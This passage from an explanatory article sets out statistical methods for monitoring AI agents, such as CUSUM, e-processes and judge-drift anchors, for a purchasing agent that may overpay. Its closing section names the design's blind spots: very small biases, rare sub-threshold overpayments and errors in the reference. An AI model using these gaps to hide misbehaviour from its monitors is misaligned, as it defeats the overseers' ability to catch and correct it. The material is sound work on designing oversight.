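To look for a bias of $0.50 per order, the company keeps a running sum. After each order, it adds the overpayment, subtracts 25 cents, and resets the sum to zero if it is negative. Suppose the sum is $3 and the next order costs $4 too much. The sum rises to $6.75. If the order after that costs $8 too little, the sum falls to −$1.50 and the company resets it to zero. With an unbiased agent, the sum loses 25 cents per order on average and keeps falling back to zero. With the biased agent, it gains 25 cents per order on average and eventually reaches the alarm threshold. The reset prevents a long record of fair orders from pushing the sum far below zero, which would hide a later bias.

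*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) explains that CUSUM adds up the logarithm of how much more likely each observation is with the change than without it. For normally distributed prices that logarithm is (d/s²)(x<sub>t</sub> − d/2), where d/2 is the 25 cents, so the rule above is the same sum expressed in dollars. CUSUM in effect considers every possible starting point for the tilt and keeps the one with the most evidence, but it only has to store one number.

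A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and slower detection. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

ln(γ)/(d²/(2s²)),

where γ is the average number of orders between false alarms. For one false alarm per 10,000 orders, this gives 9.21/0.005, or about 1,840 orders. But this is only a first-order approximation, and it is a poor one for small tilts. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, solved the equations numerically, and their answer for a shift of this size is 605 orders. The approximation sets the threshold too high. A sum of about $195 is enough for one false alarm per 10,000 orders, while the approximation implies about $460.

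The table converts their results into dollars, with noise of $5 and a CUSUM tuned to each tilt. The delays apply to a tilt that begins when the sum is at zero. This includes a tilt present from the first order if the company uses an outside reference.

| Average overpayment | Average orders until the alarm | Loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 5,637 | $282 |
| $0.50 | 605 | $303 |
| $2.50 | 49 | $122 |
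| $5.00 | 15 | $74 |

At five cents, a true alarm takes more than half as long as a false one, so it is weak evidence of a tilt.

CUSUM is the fastest rule in the worst case if its users know the size of the change, but a poor guess can slow it greatly. Zhou, Rong and colleagues point out that some AI systems already run badly tuned versions of it unintentionally. Several of these systems store useful lessons and count votes for and against each one. Equal weights are right for a lesson whose reliability falls from 95% to 5%. If it falls only to 75%, successes still outnumber failures, so the count keeps favoring the lesson. One failure should then weigh about as much as seven successes, which detects the change 5.7 to 13 times as fast as equal weights do, depending on the false alarm rate. In tests with five language models, vote counters gave 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as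 the team's own method.

### Betting against an unbiased agent

An e-process is another way to check continually, and it works like a series of bets with play money. The company starts with $1 and bets before each order that the agent will overpay. If it stakes 2% of its current wealth per dollar of overpayment, an order that is $3 too expensive multiplies its wealth by 1.06, and one that is $3 too cheap multiplies it by 0.94. In symbols,

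M<sub>t</sub> = M<sub>t−1</sub>·(1 + λx<sub>t</sub>),

with λ = 0.02. The company can choose λ again before each order, as long as it uses only past orders and can't lose more than it has.

If the agent is unbiased, these bets are fair, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The tester's wealth is then an e-process, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines by the condition that its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. So if the company raises an alarm when its $1 has become $20, an unbiased agent has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it. This holds however often anyone checks and whatever makes them stop, and the prices needn't follow a normal distribution.

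The logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.005 per order when the agent is biased, so reaching $20 takes about 600 orders on average. Detecting the bias 90% of the time takes about 1,200 orders, compared with 860 for the single planned test. The extra orders are needed to allow checking at any time.

A valid e-process can still fail to detect a real bias. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a bettor who never stakes anything and so never raises any alarm, true or false. Bets that are too aggressive also fail. With the purchasing agent, staking more than about 4% per dollar makes the wealth shrink in the long run, even though the agent is overpaying. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the bets are designed for an event that happens 80% of the time but the true rate is 55%.

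A long record of fair orders also drains the bettor's wealth. After 1,000 of them, the original $1 has typically shrunk to less than a cent, and the agent would have to overpay on about 1,000 more just to restore it. The solution is to start a new $1 bet at every order and add up the wealth from all of them:

R<sub>t</sub> = (1 + R<sub>t−1</sub>)(1 + λx<sub>t</sub>).

Raising the alarm when R reaches 10,000 guarantees at least 10,000 orders between false alarms on average. This method is a form of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s and is closely related to CUSUM. For a shift the size of the purchasing agent's, Moustakides and colleagues found the procedure slower than CUSUM if the shift begins when monitoring starts (684 orders against 605) and slightly faster if it begins long afterward (516 against 531).

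### When the judge changes

When a language model grades the agent's work, a falling score may mean that the agent has become worse or that the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes with anchors, a fixed set of 200 items that people have already graded. The current grader regrades one anchor for every five new items. Changes in the agent can't affect the anchors, so a shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores must come from the grader.

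Li tested three ways to monitor that gap on streams of 1,200 items, using two sets of human ratings, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. In some streams, a newer Gemini model replaced the judge after item 300 and graded slightly more generously, by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | False alarms on stable streams | Runs in which it detected the new judge |
|---|---|---|
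| Rolling test at the 5% level, repeated at every observation | 67–75% | Meaningless with so many false alarms |
| Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, tuned on stable streams | 3–8% | 8% for answers, 40% for summaries |
| E-process | 3% | 97% for answers, 83% for summaries |

Li describes the rolling test as the usual industry practice. Some of its alarms came before the judge had changed. The e-process was much more reliable but took about 500 items to detect the new judge.

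A company can detect a change in the judge and still misinterpret it. A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the monitor for those scores may raise its alarm first. When an artificial shift made the judge harsher, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs with only 50 anchors and one regrading per 20 items. With 200 anchors and more frequent regrading, it never made this mistake. The system had more difficulty with a real change, in which Li instructed the judge to grade more strictly. On assistants' answers, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs if it waited up to 300 items for the anchors before deciding.

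Anchors reveal changes in a judge, but they don't detect that a judge has always been too generous, because its original gap from the human grades is the baseline. The company can see that gap when the judge first grades the anchors, and should correct for it then.

### Dependent steps and changing work

In practice, an agent's steps are rarely independent. If half of each order's random error carries over to the next, the variance of a long total triples, and the single test needs about 2,600 orders instead of 860. A company that ignores this will mistake a bad week in the market for evidence that its agent is biased.

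A detector that treats each whole run as one piece of evidence doesn't have to model how the steps within a run depend on one another. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a program that scores an agent's work after every step. It uses past runs to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. It records the highest value this ratio reached in each successful run and sets the alarm threshold so that few successful runs would exceed it. The steps can depend on one another in any way, provided that new runs resemble the past ones. With the paper's settings, a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 116 successful runs.

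On questions that required several searches, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, the original scores flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. It was designed to predict failure, so it would probably miss an agent that overpays but completes every order, since those runs count as successes.

An e-process can also allow for dependence by testing whether the next score's expected value, given everything so far, exceeds a limit. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) tested such a detector on simulated streams with no real change. The detector raised no false alarms when each value depended on the previous one, and raised them in 1% of runs in the hardest case. For the purchasing agent, a simpler remedy is to subtract what a rule buying on the same day would have paid from the agent's cost, which removes most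 of what a bad week adds to every order.

Changes in the work also make bias harder to detect. Suppose the company starts buying laptops, with noise of $100 per order. In a plain dollar total, that noise hides the tilt on office supplies. CUSUM's original form solves this by weighting each order by d/s² for its category. A $10 tilt on laptops then provides as much evidence per order as a $0.50 tilt on supplies.

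Detectors based on an agent's general behaviour are harder to adjust. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applied CUSUM to records of agents' outputs, uncertainty and tool use in 2,823 runs. A detector calibrated on one model flagged 75% of healthy runs by another and did not distinguish good runs from bad. After recalibration on the second model, it ranked a bad run above a good one 88.5% of the time. Changing the agent's model therefore requires a new baseline, which will include any bias the new model has.

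Dubey's results also illustrate why short runs are difficult. When three or fewer steps remained after the fault, CUSUM with a memory of earlier steps detected 9 percentage points more failures than a method that evaluated each step alone. When nine or more steps remained, it detected 40 percentage points more.

### Unknown directions and many features

CUSUM needs the direction and size of the bias it is meant to detect. For prices, the company can run one sum for overpayment and another for underpayment, which may indicate poor goods. If the company doesn't know the size of the bias, it can run several sums, each tuned to a different size, or estimate the size as it goes. Wang and Xie review both options, among others.

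Text can change in far more ways than a price can, so in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the bettor guess the direction of the change. Before each new text arrives, the bettor uses the earlier ones to propose a feature that may have become more common. It then wins or loses according to how the new text compares with 30 texts from before monitoring began. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. A bettor that used a language model to propose features soon picked ambience, and it detected the change almost as fast as a detector given the true direction.

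The team also monitored clinical notes that an AI system drafted at a university hospital, before and after a known model update. The adaptive detectors detected the update much faster than those with a fixed direction, but many doctors said the update had improved the notes. A detector that looks for any change doesn't distinguish improvements from losses, so it suits a company that has the resources to investigate and no direct measure of harm.

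Watching many features at once raises the chance of a false alarm, but pooling too much of the work can hide the problem. Li simulated a decline confined to one topic and one quality measure. Separate monitors for each topic detected it, while a monitor that pooled all the topics missed it at all three budgets tested.

Suppose the purchasing agent buys equal numbers of goods in 30 categories and overpays by $0.50 in only one. The average overpayment across all orders is less than two cents, and a pooled e-process would need about 540,000 orders to detect it, even with ideal bets. If the company runs 30 separate e-processes instead, it has to raise each alarm threshold from $20 to $600 to keep the overall false alarm chance at 5%. This only doubles the evidence required, because evidence grows with the logarithm of wealth. Detecting the bias then takes about 1,300 orders in the affected category,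 or 38,000 across the company.

### Planting a tilt to test the detector

A silent detector may mean that the agent is unbiased or that the detector doesn't work. The company can test the detector by adding $0.50 to every price in a copy of its old records and counting how often it raises an alarm.

Şenol's study shows why this check is useful. One version replaced the conversation with a verified summary of the records at each turn to remove the early collapse. The only declines left to detect came from scheduled increases in difficulty. CUSUM, with settings developed on GPT-4o mini, detected the decline in 6 of 18 such conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

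Part of the reason was a flaw in the monitor. It averaged 20 turns and discarded its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, though some of the changes came at turn 34. When Şenol introduced a 30-point drop at turn 31 of simulated conversations, this monitor never detected it by turn 33. A version without the waiting period detected it 45% of the time. On the real conversations with Llama 3 70B, the revised version detected 14 of 18 scheduled changes but raised alarms in 3 of 12 conversations with no scheduled change.

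Planted faults are usually easier to find than natural ones. Dubey found that monitors that worked on many planted failures ranked natural ones no better than chance unless the monitors were recalibrated. Adding $0.50 to old prices tests whether the arithmetic works, but not whether the reference would reveal a real bias. To test the reference, the company could secretly instruct a copy of the agent to favour one supplier and check whether the monitor detects the bias.

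### A design for the purchasing agent

For each order, a separate program collects quotes from a list of suppliers that the agent doesn't control and applies a simple purchasing rule. The score is the full cost of the agent's purchase, including delays and defects, minus the full cost of the rule's choice. If a language model estimates the cost of defects from delivery notes, the company also has people assess 200 old orders and has the model reassess one of them for every five new orders. Any order that differs from the reference by more than $20 goes to the single-order alarm and isn't added to the sum.

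The company pools data from all copies that use the same model version and runs two CUSUMs, one in each direction, with the 25-cent allowance. Each raises an alarm when its sum reaches $227, and together they give about one false alarm per 10,000 orders. A $0.50 tilt takes about 730 orders to detect, or seven or eight per copy with 100 copies, and costs about $370 in that time. If investigating an alarm costs $1,000, false alarms add an average of ten cents per order, a fifth of what the tilt costs per order.

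The company runs an e-process for each of its ten largest categories to detect overpayment. Each e-process raises an alarm when its starting $1 has grown to $200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all ten below 5%. Before launch and after every model update, the company also replays old requests with the quotes in a different order and tests the whole system with a deliberately added bias.

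When an alarm goes off, the company first checks the reference prices and the reassessed old orders, in case the measurement has changed. It then looks for the categories and suppliers responsible, and lets the simple rule make those purchases in the meantime. The company has to change what causes the bias, for example by requiring three quotes before every purchase, and then restart the sums from zero. If it only rolled the agent back and tried again, the agent would probably overpay a second time. Rollback can work well for other faults. In Dubey's tests, it rescued 45% of failing runs, against 16% for rerunning them, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%.

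This design would still miss very small biases. If the agent overpaid by five cents an order, the upward sum would take about 11,500 orders to raise an alarm, compared with 20,000 for an unbiased agent. The design would also miss a moderate error with a rare trigger. If an agent overpays by $15 on two orders in a thousand, each overpayment is below the $20 limit and the average bias is three cents an order.

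Errors in the reference would go unnoticed as well. If the separate program uses the same supplier list as the agent, and every supplier on it is expensive, the difference between their costs will be close to zero. The design compares only what the orders cost, so it would also miss both of them ordering more toner than the office needs. Somebody would have to count the toner in the stockroom to find this waste.
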